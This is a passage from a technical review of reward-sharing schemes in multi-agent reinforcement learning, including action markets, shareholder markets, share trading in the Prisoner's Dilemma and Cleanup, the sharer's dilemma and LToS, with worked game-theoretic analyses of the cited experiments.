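Selling a share gives the buyer a reason to consider the seller's reward, but gives the seller no new reason to consider the buyer's. Suppose only agent 1 sells in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that agent 2 receives a fraction d of agent 1's reward. If agent 2 defects, it gains 1 directly but lowers agent 1's reward by 2, so it loses 2d through its share. If d exceeds one half, agent 2 cooperates whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 still defects because it has no share in agent 2's reward.

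Whether a one-sided sale is attractive also depends on the absolute size of the rewards, which doesn't affect the thresholds. Adding a constant to every reward changes what a share is worth but not whether cooperating is better than defecting. If we add 3 to all the rewards, each agent gets 1 under mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With d = 0.55, agent 1 defects and keeps 1.35, and agent 2 cooperates and receives 1.65, so both do better than under mutual defection. With the original negative rewards, agent 2 would have bought a share in agent 1's losses and would end up with −3 instead of the −2 it gets under mutual defection. Under the solvency rule, payments come only out of positive rewards, and the paper doesn't specify whether a shareholder also bears part of a loss.

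### Paying for actions: the two-agent origin

The action market is older than the general framework. Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Action Markets in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with an example in which two agents compete for a coin worth 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. Each has an even chance of getting the coin, so on average agent 1 gets 0.5 and agent 2 gets 1. If agent 2 pays agent 1 a reward of 1 to step back, both get 1, and the total rises from 1.5 to 2. At that price, all of the improvement goes to agent 1, but any price between 0.5 and 1 would leave both better off.

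Formally, each agent chooses an action of its own together with an offer, which consists of an action for the other agent and a price p ≥ 0. With two agents, agent 1's shaped reward is

r′₁ = r₁ + p₂δ₂₁ − p₁δ₁₂,

where δ₁₂ is 1 if agent 2 performed the action that agent 1 named at that same step, and 0 otherwise. Although the definition lets agents choose prices, the experiments used a single fixed price, and finding prices remained an open problem.

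The first experiment used this repeated game, with agent 1's reward first:

| | Agent 2 picks action 1 | Agent 2 picks action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks action 1** | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks action 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Action 1 is dominant for both agents. Without trading, independent learners settled on it and earned a total reward of 1, although a total of 4 was possible. If agent 1 pays agent 2 a reward of 1 for choosing action 2, agent 1 keeps 3 and agent 2 gets 1, which is better for both. Over 100 runs of 2,500 steps, the total reward of the trading agents fell for about the first 1,000 steps, then rose steadily to well above that of the agents without trading.

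In the other experiment, which used Coin, Schmid and colleagues let agents pay for only one action, "step back", which means any move away from the current coin. They set the price at 1.25, more than the 1 an agent gets for taking the coin and less than the 2 the coin's rightful owner would lose. Each agent had a budget of 2.5 per coin, enough to pay twice. Paying twice costs more than the 2 it saves, so it is worthwhile only if the owner then collects the coin for another 1.

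With two agents (80 runs of 1,000 episodes), rewards never improved without trading. With trading, each agent's reward rose, and agents of the matching colour collected a larger fraction of the coins. A four-agent version (10 runs of 10,000 episodes) showed the same pattern, although *Stochastic Market Games* later describes the evaluation as limited to two agents.

With two agents, the number of trades rose steeply in the first 200 episodes and then slowly declined. Schmid and colleagues suspect that agents stopped making offers in the hope that the other would step back anyway. This is to be expected under the market's rules, since an agent can always save money by withdrawing an offer if the other agent doesn't notice in time to react.

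### The Conflict game

The 2021 paper begins its own experiments with a two-player game with an adjustable amount of conflict. Each agent chooses between two actions, and Agent 1 always wants the choices to match. Agent 2 also wants them to match when the conflict parameter α is 0, but increasingly prefers them to differ as α grows. Schmid and colleagues set the two agents' basic rewards for matching choices at 0.375 and 2.625, a total of 3.

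The reported totals fit a game in which the two agents earn a combined 3 − α if they make the same choice and α if they make different choices. The best possible total then falls from 3 at α = 0 to 1.5 at α = 1.5, and rises back to 3 at α = 3. When α is high, one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ, so one of them always has a reason to change its choice. If the agents end up choosing at random, their total would average 1.5, however high the best possible total is.

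Independent learners without a market kept up with the best total while it was falling but lagged increasingly behind once it began to rise. With the action market, the same learners reached or came close to the best total at every level of α. The paper reports 25 runs of 4,000 steps for each level. Schmid's dissertation reports 20 runs and adds that the market fell slightly short of the best total around α = 1.5, where coordination turns into conflict.

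Agent 1 gets only 0.375 from equal choices, so at high α agent 2 can compensate it for giving them up and still come out ahead. An offer for one particular action may also help the agents settle on one of the two ways of differing. When the agents' interests agreed, the market made no difference, which is reassuring because the extra actions could have made learning harder. The paper gives no price for this game, so it isn't clear how much mutual gain was possible at each α.

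### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the negative price

Schmid and colleagues also tested the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging results over 1,000 runs of 4,000 steps each. Independent Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action and mostly choose the one with the highest estimate, usually ended in mutual defection. With an action market, they switched to mutual cooperation after about 500 steps and reached the maximum reward, but only if the price was negative (the reported price is −1.9).

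At a positive price p, mutual cooperation is never a pure equilibrium of the one-shot game. A one-step best responder chooses the best reply to what the other agent is doing in the current round and ignores the future. The two agents choose their actions and offers at the same moment, so an offer can't influence what the other agent does in that round. An agent that offers to pay for an action loses p if the other performs it and nothing otherwise, so making no offer is always at least as good. If agent 1 cooperates because agent 2 pays it to, agent 2 does better by dropping the offer, and agent 1 then returns to defecting.

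A negative price reverses the payment, so an agent that names an action collects 1.9 from the other agent if the other performs that action. The table uses the rewards −1, −3, 0 and −2 and shows agent 1's reward for each of its actions, before adding anything agent 1 collects through its own offer.

| | Agent 2 names defection and cooperates | Agent 2 names defection and defects | Agent 2 names cooperation and cooperates | Agent 2 names cooperation and defects |
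|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1 | −3 | −2.9 | −4.9 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1.9 | −3.9 | 0 | −2 |

If agent 2 always names defection, agent 1 loses an extra 1.9 by defecting, so cooperating is 0.9 better in every case. This acts as a fine for defecting, and if both agents imposed it, the dilemma would be gone. But agent 2 can name either action. When agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 earns 1.9 by naming cooperation and nothing by naming defection.

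If both agents cooperate and both name defection, nobody pays and both get −1. Agent 1 can then collect 1.9 from agent 2 by naming cooperation instead. Agent 2 now gets −2.9 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it does better by defecting. Agent 1 then does better by naming defection, and agent 2 goes back to cooperating. Every other combination also gives at least one agent a reason to change, so the one-shot game has no pure equilibrium.

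It does have an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. If agent 2 cooperated more than half the time, agent 1 would always name cooperation, and agent 2 would stop cooperating. If agent 2 cooperated less than half the time, agent 1 would always name defection, and agent 2 would always cooperate. So agent 2 must cooperate exactly half the time and, by the same reasoning, so must agent 1. Each agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting only if the other names cooperation about 24 per cent of the time. The pair's average total is −3 per round, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

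The same argument holds for any Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the charge is q and the rewards are T for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. In mutual cooperation, each agent collects q and pays q, so it gets R. An agent that switches to defecting still collects q but stops paying, so it gets T + q, which is more. Mutual cooperation therefore isn't an equilibrium of the one-shot game, even when the rewards are positive, as in the version in Schmid's dissertation, where mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 1. Mutual defection is an equilibrium only if q is no larger than P − S. An outcome with one cooperator is never an equilibrium, because the cooperator prefers to defect.

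This conflicts with the experiment, where the agents reliably cooperated, and with the market's stated purpose of changing the rules so that cooperation becomes dominant. The learners must have come to cooperate some other way.

The agents' early behaviour may be part of the answer. Q-learners act almost at random early in training. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, naming either action costs 0.95 on average at a price of 1.9, so the agents soon learn to make no offers and are left with the original game. At a price of −1.9, naming an action earns 0.95 on average, so the agents use the market. Because they also tend towards defection at first, naming defection earns more, and defecting soon becomes expensive.

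It is harder to explain why they then kept cooperating. In the dissertation's runs of the Conflict game, the chance of a random action fell from 1 to 0.0001 over the first 500 steps. If the Prisoner's Dilemma runs used the same schedule, exploration ended at about the time when cooperation set in. Two agents that had by then settled on cooperating and naming defection would hardly ever try naming cooperation, so they wouldn't discover that it earns more reward. If this conjecture is right, the cooperation depends on the agents not learning for long enough to discover this, which would be easy to test by letting them go on exploring. Another possibility is that the agents learned to react to earlier rounds, in which case repetition alone could support cooperation, but Schmid and colleagues consider that unlikely for simple learners.

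The positive price worked in the 2018 matrix game, which also has simultaneous offers. But only agent 2 had to change its behaviour in that game, and the trade raised agent 1's reward from 0.5 to 3. While agent 2 kept to action 1, an offer for action 2 cost almost nothing, and when agent 2 tried action 2, both agents did much better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards of −1, −3, 0 and −2, the corresponding trade at a price of 1.5 would improve each agent's reward by only 0.5. The 2018 learning rate was also much lower, at 0.001, so an agent that dropped its offer would have lost its partner's cooperation only slowly. These differences might explain the contrasting results, though no experiment has separated their effects.

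### Does every trade help both sides?

Schmid and colleagues argue for markets on the grounds that voluntary trades are Pareto improvements, making at least one side better off and nobody worse off, as long as they don't harm outsiders. The dissertation makes the stronger claim that every trade benefits at least two sides. This is plausible for a sale in a shop, where both parties know the terms and either can walk away, but the two markets here don't quite meet those conditions.

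In the action market, the agent that performs an action doesn't agree to the trade. If the other agent happens to have named that action, the market function transfers the price to the performer. At a positive price the performer can only gain, but the payer may well lose, because it also pays when the other agent would have done the same thing for nothing. In Coin, for instance, an agent that moves at random often steps away from the coin anyway. The payer could avoid this loss by making no offers.

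At a negative price that option disappears, because an agent that never makes an offer still pays 1.9 whenever the other names the action it takes. It can't be sure of avoiding the charge, since the other agent can name either cooperation or defection. The argument from voluntary trade therefore doesn't apply to the only price setting that produced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Letting the second agent accept or refuse the offer would restore consent, which is roughly what formal contract schemes do.

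The experimenter also sets the price and may get it wrong. At a price of 2.5 for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a completed trade would leave the payer worse off than mutual defection. Unpaid debts can hurt an agent that gave something up for a payment that doesn't arrive before the episode ends. With more than two agents, the caveat about outsiders also matters. Two agents could gain from a deal that leaves a third with nothing, and harm to others is the original problem in a social dilemma.

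Schmid and colleagues distinguish their markets from gifting, in which agents simply reward each other, arguing that a market matches an offer to buy with an offer to sell. This is true of shares, which trade only if both agents choose to, but the action market is closer to conditional gifting.

Phan and colleagues describe peer incentivization, the family to which these schemes belong, as agents learning to reward or penalise each other. The 2018 action market can only reward, because its prices start at zero. The 2021 version with a negative price is a system of penalties, though a crude one that can penalise cooperators as well as defectors. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, a later variant described in the dissertation, makes the penalties explicit by having agents punish each other instead of offering positive incentives.

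### Smartfactory and Refinery

Schmid and colleagues then tested both markets with 4, 8 and 16 agents in two environments they designed, which are closer to scheduling problems than to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In **Smartfactory**, each agent must visit a list of machines and gets a reward only after visiting all of them. A machine stays out of service for 8 steps after an agent uses it, so agents get in each other's way. Some agents have high-priority tasks worth 5 and others low-priority tasks worth 1. The group does best if the low-priority agents let the others go first, but a low-priority agent gets nothing for waiting.

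Suppose that a high-priority and a low-priority agent need the same machine and only one of them can finish its task. The high-priority task earns a reward of 5 and the low-priority task earns 1. If each agent is equally likely to get the machine, their expected rewards are 2.5 and 0.5. If the high-priority agent sells the other a share d of its reward, the low-priority agent gets 5d by giving way and 1 by going first, so it gives way when d is above 0.2. The high-priority agent then keeps 5(1 − d), which is more than 2.5 when d is below 0.5. With d between 0.2 and 0.5, both agents gain and the total expected reward rises from 3 to 5.

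**Refinery** has two types of agent. Refiners can either consume a raw resource for a reward of 0.02 or refine it, but they can't consume what they have refined. Consumers can't refine, and get 5 for each refined unit. Refining is better for the group but earns the refiner nothing. Only refiners face this conflict, because consumers have no tempting alternative that would harm anyone, and a very small transfer resolves it. If a refiner holds a share d in the reward of the consumer that uses its output, refining is worth 5d to the refiner, which exceeds 0.02 once d is above 0.4 per cent. The size of the transfer therefore matters little, and the difficulty is getting the agents to discover the trade.

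The experiments compared two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, each with no market, a shareholder market or an action market. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the value of each action. PPO adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each change. Schmid and colleagues used MADDPG as another baseline. Its agents train with a central critic that has more information than any single agent. All figures are averages over 20 runs, and the paper shows the totals for 8 and 16 agents.

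In every setting, the highest total came from agents with one of the two markets. No learner without a market, including MADDPG, did better than one would expect from self-interested agents, so MADDPG's extra information during training didn't make up for the lack of an incentive to cooperate. The markets worked better with DQN than with PPO, which did noticeably worse with the action market than with the shareholder market. Schmid and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible actions, which is larger in the action market and grows with the number of agents.

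The experiments did not include agents that learned from the team's total reward or an equal division of it, so the results show that markets improve on selfish learning but not how they compare with sharing all rewards. In Refinery especially, even a tiny fixed share might have done as well as a learned one.

Schmid and colleagues also varied the action price and the share dividend, and looked at how the total reward was split between high-priority and low-priority agents. Outcomes were more efficient with a market than without one at every level they tried. Higher prices and dividends shifted reward towards the low-priority agents, more strongly in the shareholder market than in the action market. Higher dividends also lowered the total reward in the shareholder market, while the action market's total depended less on the price.

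The paper doesn't explain why high dividends reduce efficiency, but the loss is consistent with how little of their own reward agents keep after selling shares. A high-priority agent that has sold a fifth of its reward to each of four others keeps only a fifth for itself. It then has little reason to hurry, and most of what it earns depends on the agents it has shares in, whose results it can hardly influence. A payment for a particular action goes to the agent that gave way and leaves the rest of the payer's reward intact. In the shareholder market, the dividend has to be large enough for the buyer to give way but small enough for the seller to keep working, and the agents can't choose it.

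## Whether agents learn to trade shares

A division of reward that makes cooperation worthwhile helps only if self-interested agents arrive at it. In the shareholder market, the agents chose when to trade, but the experimenters set the size of each share. In their 2023 experiments, Kölle and colleagues let pairs of learners decide how much of each other's reward to hold, and compared the results with those under a division imposed from outside.

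### Five versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma

All five versions use the rewards −1, −3, 0 and −2. The agents learn with an actor-critic method, in which each agent also learns to predict its future reward and judges its actions against that prediction. An agent's policy can depend on what happened in the previous round and, in the versions with sharing, on the trading choices or the current division.

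| Version | States an agent can distinguish | Pair's total per round after training |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 4 | −4 |
| Equal division, imposed | 4 | −2 |
| Choice to share, made together with each action | 8 | −4 |
| Trading in steps of 50% | 36 | −2 |
| Trading in steps of 10% | 132 | −2 |

When agents choose with each action whether to share their rewards, they have four options, because they can cooperate or defect and can share or keep. The game splits the pair's reward equally only if both agents choose to share in that round. The agents ended up defecting, as they did without any sharing.

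In the two trading versions, each agent starts with all of its own reward. In every round it picks an action and also asks to hold more of its own reward, hold more of the other's, or make no change. A trade happens only if both agents ask for the same kind of change. They then swap equal fractions of their rewards, without a price. Kölle and colleagues lengthened the episodes from 5 rounds to 40 to leave time for trading. When the agents traded in steps of 50%, they learned slowly and drifted towards mutual defection before recovering. With steps of 10%, each settled on keeping about 40% of its own reward.

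The agents gave away more of their reward than they needed to, since cooperating is dominant for any agent whose own share is below two-thirds. But they have no incentive to raise their shares back to that threshold, because mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 under any equal division.

It is less clear how the agents got there. Each trade moves 10%, so the first three lower an agent's own share from 100% to 70%. Defecting is still dominant at that share, so these trades bring no benefit by themselves. Random exploration may have taken the agents past this point. If both choose at random among the three trading options, they agree on a trade in two rounds out of nine, or up to about nine times in an episode. They would then reach low own shares by accident, learn to cooperate there, and only later learn to trade their way back to those shares. This explanation would also fit the early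 drift towards defection, but Kölle and colleagues didn't test it.

### Why the order of decisions matters

The failure of the version with a choice to share in every round is easiest to see from agent 1's rewards:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 cooperates and shares | Agent 2 cooperates and keeps | Agent 2 defects and shares | Agent 2 defects and keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates and shares** | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |
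| **Cooperates and keeps** | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| **Defects and shares** | −1.5 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **Defects and keeps** | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Kölle and colleagues call defecting without sharing dominant, which is slightly too strong. Against a partner that defects and shares, agent 1 does better by cooperating and sharing (−1.5 instead of −2). But defecting and sharing never does better than defecting without sharing, and it does worse against a partner that cooperates and shares. If we rule out defecting and sharing for both agents, defecting without sharing is the best reply to every remaining strategy. An agent can stop sharing at the same moment it defects, so it keeps the whole gain.

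In Cleanup, Kölle and colleagues had the agents fix the division of rewards before acting. Each agent proposes keeping 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its own reward, and the higher proposal applies to both. They didn't test this rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but we can calculate its effect there. If the higher proposal is 60% or less, cooperating would be dominant and each agent would get −1 per round. If it is 80% or 100%, defecting would be dominant and each would get −2.

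| | Agent 2 names 60% or less | Agent 2 names 80% or 100% |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 names 60% or less** | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| **Agent 1 names 80% or 100%** | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Naming a low number is never worse than naming a high one, because an offer to share binds an agent only if the other agent is bound too. Naming a low number is better whenever the other agent also names one, so agreeing to share is weakly dominant.

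Weak dominance gives a learner little guidance, however. If the other agent always names 100%, nothing agent 1 names makes any difference, so two agents that both name 100% are also in equilibrium. Two agents that name numbers at random both name low enough numbers in 16 of 36 cases. But as long as they still cooperate and defect at random, they get −1.5 on average under every division, so they can't learn which division is better until they have learned to act differently when their own shares are low.

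The versions with trading during the episode worked even though the agents traded and acted in the same round, probably because undoing a trade takes both agents. An agent that has swapped half its reward can't take it back on its own when it wants to defect. The arrangement has to keep an agent from leaving on its own at the moment it acts, and an agreement before the episode is just the simplest way to do that.

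The argument also assumes that both agents expect to do badly without a deal, as they should in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Willis and colleagues give the counterexample of Chicken, where a lone defector gets 4 and two cooperators get 3 each. A player who believes the opponent will cooperate anyway expects 4 without an agreement, and so has no reason to sign one that leads to 3.

### Cleanup with two and three agents

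The two-agent game uses a map of 7 by 7 cells, with one agent starting in the river and the other near the apples. Kölle and colleagues report the three-agent experiments in full in a longer workshop version of the work from 2022. Those experiments use a 10 by 10 map, and the third agent starts in the middle.

| Scheme | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Total stays very low | Total stays very low |
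| LIO | One cleans, one harvests | Nobody specialises in cleaning, total does not rise |
| Equal division, imposed | One cleans, one harvests | Agents divide the work, but differently from run to run |
| Own share fixed before the episode | One cleans, one harvests; total about 11 | Agents divide the work; total about 7 |
| Voluntary common pool | Not tested | Nobody learns to clean |

Kölle and colleagues call LIO's failure with three agents puzzling, and take it as a reason to doubt that LIO works with more agents or on more complicated maps. They changed the number of agents and the size of the map together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

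Equal division worked with three agents, but their roles varied between runs. The agent nearest the river became the cleaner in four runs out of five, and the one in the middle harvested in three and cleaned in two. When agents named their own shares, they took the same roles in every run, but the shares they named never settled and moved like a random walk. Kölle and colleagues suggest that the agents may need more training, that any share within some range may work equally well, or that the agents may be unable to find a good arrangement.

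The rule may account for part of this. Taking the highest number raises the share an agent keeps even when agents name numbers at random, to an average of 69% with two agents and 79% with three. That leaves little to share, and the total of 11 with two agents was lower than Kölle and colleagues had hoped. They also weren't sure that either total was stable. But an agent that starts in the river gives up few apples by cleaning, so even a small stake in the harvest might be enough to keep it there. This would explain why the agents kept their roles even though the share varied.

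The voluntary pool failed completely. Before each episode, every agent decided whether to join, and the members then split their combined rewards equally. A small public goods game illustrates the problem. Three agents each have one unit they can contribute, and contributions are doubled and divided equally among all three.

- If all three join the pool, contributing pays for each of them, and each ends up with 2.
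- If two join, contributing still pays for those two, because each holds half of the other's reward. They end up with 1.33 each. The outsider gets the same 1.33 from their contributions and keeps its own unit as well, for a total of 2.33.
- If only one joins or none do, nobody contributes and each agent keeps 1.

Each agent would therefore like to be the only one outside the pool. The rule that uses the highest own share removes this temptation, because an agent that names 100% ends sharing for the whole group and gets 1 instead of 2. But it also lets a single stubborn or badly trained agent block sharing for everybody.

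By this calculation, a pool of two should still be stable, since a member that leaves would drop from 1.33 to 1. The Cleanup agents didn't form even a stable pool of two, perhaps because the pool changes from one episode to the next and makes a cleaner's reward too unreliable to learn from.

### The sharer's dilemma

An agent can also give reward away without any agreement. Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, gave each agent i a choice of action aᵢ and of an amount gᵢ ≥ 0 to give away. The other n − 1 agents divide the gift equally. The agent then maximises

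uᵢ = rᵢ − gᵢ + (Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ) / (n − 1).

Unlike a share, the gift is an amount the agent chooses each time it acts. In the reported experiments, an agent could not give away more than it earned.

The agents are producers in a market. In the simple version each chooses an output between 0.1 and 4 and earns

rᵢ = aᵢ / (Σⱼ aⱼ)^ξ,

where ξ lies between 2 and 4. An agent's reward grows with its own output and shrinks as total output grows. With ten agents and ξ = 2, all producing 0.1 earns the group a total of 1. But from there each agent gains by producing more, and if they all end up at the maximum of 4, the total is 0.025. A second version, the logistic market, uses S-shaped curves for production and price.

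Belzner and colleagues ran both markets with 10, 50 and 100 agents. Some agents, the defectors, cannot give. Each agent draws 100 random combinations of output and gift from a normal distribution and tells the others what it drew. It keeps the quarter that would benefit it most, shifts its distribution halfway towards those, and repeats this 100 times. The agents do not learn a policy over time.

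Averaged over ten runs, the group's total reward rose with the number of agents that could share, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. But defectors earned more than sharers. Belzner and colleagues conclude that deciding whether to share is itself a social dilemma with no rational answer for a self-interested agent, because a sharer may be exploited and a defector may end up with less than if it had shared.

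Under the formula for uᵢ, each unit an agent gives away lowers uᵢ by exactly one unit and brings nothing back in the same round, so giving nothing is best whatever the others do. In a group of 100, a gift of 1 is worth only about 0.01 to each recipient, and careful producers receive as much of it as reckless ones. The gifts of others can still restrain an agent somewhat, because earnings cap how much each agent can give. An agent that floods the market lowers everyone's earnings, which reduces the most that the others can give.

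Much of the sharing in the simple market could be a by-product of exploration, although Belzner and colleagues describe all the behaviour as emergent because the algorithm optimises the size of the gifts. To keep agents exploring, the algorithm never lets the standard deviation of the gifts fall below 0.2, and it resets negative gifts to zero. An agent whose average gift has fallen to zero therefore still draws a positive gift about half the time. When ten agents produce at the maximum, each earns only 0.0025, so nearly every positive draw exceeds the agent's whole reward. The algorithm caps the gift at that reward, and the agent gives away everything it earned. Running the experiment again with a smaller minimum standard deviation would show whether exploration explains the sharing.

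A defector that earns more than the sharers in its group would not necessarily lose by becoming a sharer, because the group would then have one more sharer. That depends on how its current reward compares with its reward after switching. In a large group, though, the formula leaves little doubt that it would lose.

All this is discouraging for unilateral sharing. Unlike a share sold to one partner, gifts of reward spread across a whole group give almost nobody a reason to protect the giver's reward, and the giver can't withhold them from members who behave badly.

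### What a share is worth

Swapping equal fractions works between identical agents because the two sides of the swap are worth the same. In the 2022 version, Kölle and colleagues examine what happens when each share has its own price. Let m₁ be the fraction of agent 1's reward that agent 2 holds, and m₂ the fraction of agent 2's reward that agent 1 holds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 2's learning rule moves it towards cooperation when

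2m₁ + m₂ > 1.

Agent 2's stake in its partner counts twice as much as the share of its own reward it has given up, because defecting reduces the partner's reward by 2 and raises its own by 1. When the two agents hold equal shares in each other, the condition becomes m > 1/3, which means each keeps less than two-thirds of its own reward, the familiar threshold.

Agent 2 would refuse the first trade even if agent 1 offered a share of its reward for free, because agent 1 never earns more than zero. Under mutual defection, a 10% share loses its holder 0.2 per round, so agent 1 would gain by giving it away. Kölle and colleagues therefore add a broker that has no interests of its own and knows how likely each agent is to cooperate. The broker sets a negative price, so that the seller pays the buyer just enough to make both indifferent. The agents are assumed to trade when indifferent, and the broker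 then sets a new price for the next trade. In 20 simulated runs of 100 episodes, the holdings rose to a cap of one half and both agents came to cooperate.

This simulation only steps through the equations. Kölle and colleagues infer that reinforcement learners would behave similarly, but their own learners swapped equal shares without a broker. The price is also calculated as if trading would not change anyone's behaviour, although that change is the reason to trade. At that price neither agent gains anything, so the trades depend entirely on the assumption about indifference. Suppose agent 2 accepts 0.2 per round to take over 10% of agent 1's reward, and both agents later cooperate. The share then reduces agent 2's reward by only 0.1 per round. A price that accounted for this would give both agents a reason to trade, but they would have to foresee how trading changes behaviour, which independent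 learners don't do.

Kölle and colleagues suggest another motive for trading shares, borrowed from finance. An agent that holds only its own reward bears all of that reward's risk, which it could reduce by diversifying. This would matter to a cautious investor, but a learner trained to maximise its expected reward is indifferent to risk, so diversification alone gives it no reason to trade.

They also claim that agents can trade shares without cost. This is nearly true for identical agents, apart from the extra learning, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma meant up to 132 states instead of 4 and episodes eight times as long. It is not true for agents that expect different rewards. If an agent that expects to earn 9 swaps half its reward for half the reward of an agent that expects to earn 1, both can expect 5, so the first gives up 4. The swap may still be a good deal for the first agent if it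 needs the other's help to earn the 9, as a harvester needs a cleaner. But then the agents have a reason to bargain over how to divide the reward, and a one-for-one swap sets that division arbitrarily.

Their other claim is that agents have no clear way to exploit each other through the market. The rule with the highest own share protects everyone, since any agent can name 100% and get what it would have had without sharing. Swaps that require consent give similar protection. But the protection comes from these rules, not from shares as such. In the voluntary pool, an outsider profits from the members' sharing, and in the version with a choice in every round, a defector that keeps its reward gets 0 from a partner that was willing to share. Nobody in these experiments trained an agent specifically to exploit the others. Belzner and colleagues also warn that the amounts agents offer reveal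 something about their private goals, which an attacker could use.

For future work, Kölle and colleagues propose a broker with a limit order book, as used by stock exchanges. Traders post the highest price at which they would buy or the lowest at which they would sell, and the exchange matches compatible offers. Prices could then differ between agents, so a productive agent could ask more for a share than an idle agent could. This seems a sensible answer to the problem of unequal swaps, but the agents would still have to work out what a share is worth to them. With three agents, the broker might also bring back the original dilemma. If two harvesters depend on one cleaner, each would prefer the other to sell the cleaner a stake, because the water gets clean either way.

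Willis and colleagues regard share trading as the only earlier idea that might meet their requirements of a single agreement, any number of agents and no prior knowledge of one another. They still prefer that agents commit once, in advance, to giving away fixed fractions of their rewards, because agents then don't have to value a stake in another agent's future. They do not specify who works out the fractions.

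Most later work also does not let agents trade shares. Guo and colleagues fix the exchange ratio and train agents at several values to find the best one. Agents earned good returns on two of their Harvest maps at a ratio of 0.75, but the open map, where restraint is harder, required a fully common reward. Agents that traded shares would have to learn to exchange different amounts on different maps of the same game.

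Agents built on large language models can negotiate terms in words instead. To set a fair price, *Shapley-Coop* (2025) divides the reward according to the Shapley value, which gives each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. In one example, an agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. If neither can earn anything alone, each deserves a net 4.5, so the agent at the door should pass on 5.5.

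*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has players agree on contracts before anyone moves, as in the Cleanup experiments. The contracts address a version of the hold-up problem, in which agents hesitate to rely on future cooperation because the benefit depends on what others do later. In one variant, the players negotiate transfers of the points they will have at the finish, which a program carries out only if they reach the goal. Like a share, such a transfer comes out of a future result, but it is conditional and the players set its size.

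## Learned reward sharing between neighbours

Agents that trade or negotiate shares have to agree on terms. A simpler approach lets each agent decide alone how much of its reward to pass on and to whom, and learn from experience which decisions work. What it learns depends on whether it judges its decisions by the group's return or its own.

*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced LToS, a reward-sharing method for networks of agents such as a city's traffic lights. The agents set how much reward they share with their neighbours to serve the whole network.

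### Two policies in every agent

LToS links agents in a graph if they can communicate. Yi and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours, so agents share reward only with neighbours. Agent i sets column i of the share matrix W, and the entries in each column sum to one so that sharing preserves the total reward.

Each agent has a high-level policy, which picks these fractions, and a low-level policy, which acts in the environment. One step runs as follows:

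1. Neighbours exchange their observations.
2. Each agent's high-level policy turns its observation into an own share and a fraction for each neighbour.
3. Neighbours tell each other these fractions, so agent i knows row i of W, its claims on itself and on others.
4. Each agent's low-level policy picks an action, given the observation and the row.
5. The environment issues the rewards, and neighbours exchange them to work out the shaped rewards.

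Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line, so that agent 2 is a neighbour of both others. Helping costs an agent 1 and gives each of its neighbours 2. Without sharing, nobody helps and everyone gets 0. If all three help, agents 1 and 3 get 1 each and agent 2 gets 3, a total of 5. Now let the high-level policies choose these fractions:

| | From agent 1 | From agent 2 | From agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
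| **To agent 1** | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **To agent 2** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **To agent 3** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Agent 1 bears 0.4 of the cost of helping and gets a quarter of the 2 that agent 2 gains, so helping is worth −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 to it, and the same to agent 3. For agent 2, helping is worth −0.5 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 1.9. All three therefore help, and their shaped rewards are 1.15, 2.7 and 1.15, which again add up to 5.

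### A collective aim for the weights

The two levels have different objectives. Each low-level policy πᵢ maximises the expected discounted sum of agent i's shaped reward. The high-level policies, together called φ, maximise the return of the whole group:

max over φ of E[ Σₜ γᵗ (r₁ + … + r_N) ], with the low-level policies at π*(φ),

where γ is the discount factor and π*(φ) is whatever the low-level policies settle on under the sharing that φ produces.

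In the line graph, this choice of objective decides whether agent 1 shares at all:

| Agent 1's choice | Who helps | Group's total | Agent 1's shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives agent 2 60% | All three | 5 | 1.15 |
| Keeps everything | Agents 2 and 3 | 4 | 2.25 |

Agent 3's gift alone is enough to make agent 2 help, so agent 1 can keep its reward, stop helping and still benefit. A high-level policy trained on the group's total return gives away 60% of agent 1's reward, while one trained on agent 1's own return keeps all of it. LToS therefore shows that agents can learn how to share when they are trained to maximise the group's return, but not that selfish agents would choose to share.

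### Training without a central controller

A single high-level policy for the whole graph would have to set every column at once. Yi and colleagues replace it with a product of separate policies:

φ(W | s) ≈ φ₁(column 1 | s) × φ₂(column 2 | s) × … × φ_N(column N | s).

This is a mean-field approximation, which treats choices that may depend on each other as independent. It would lose nothing if every agent saw the full state and chose its fractions without randomness, but agents see only their surroundings. If agents 1 and 3 can each persuade agent 2 to help by giving it reward, both may give or neither may, because they choose separately.

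An agent also needs a way to evaluate its own column. Sharing preserves the total reward, so the agents' expected shaped returns add up to the group's expected return. Agent i therefore needs only the terms in that sum that its column affects, which Yi and colleagues argue are its own and its neighbours'.

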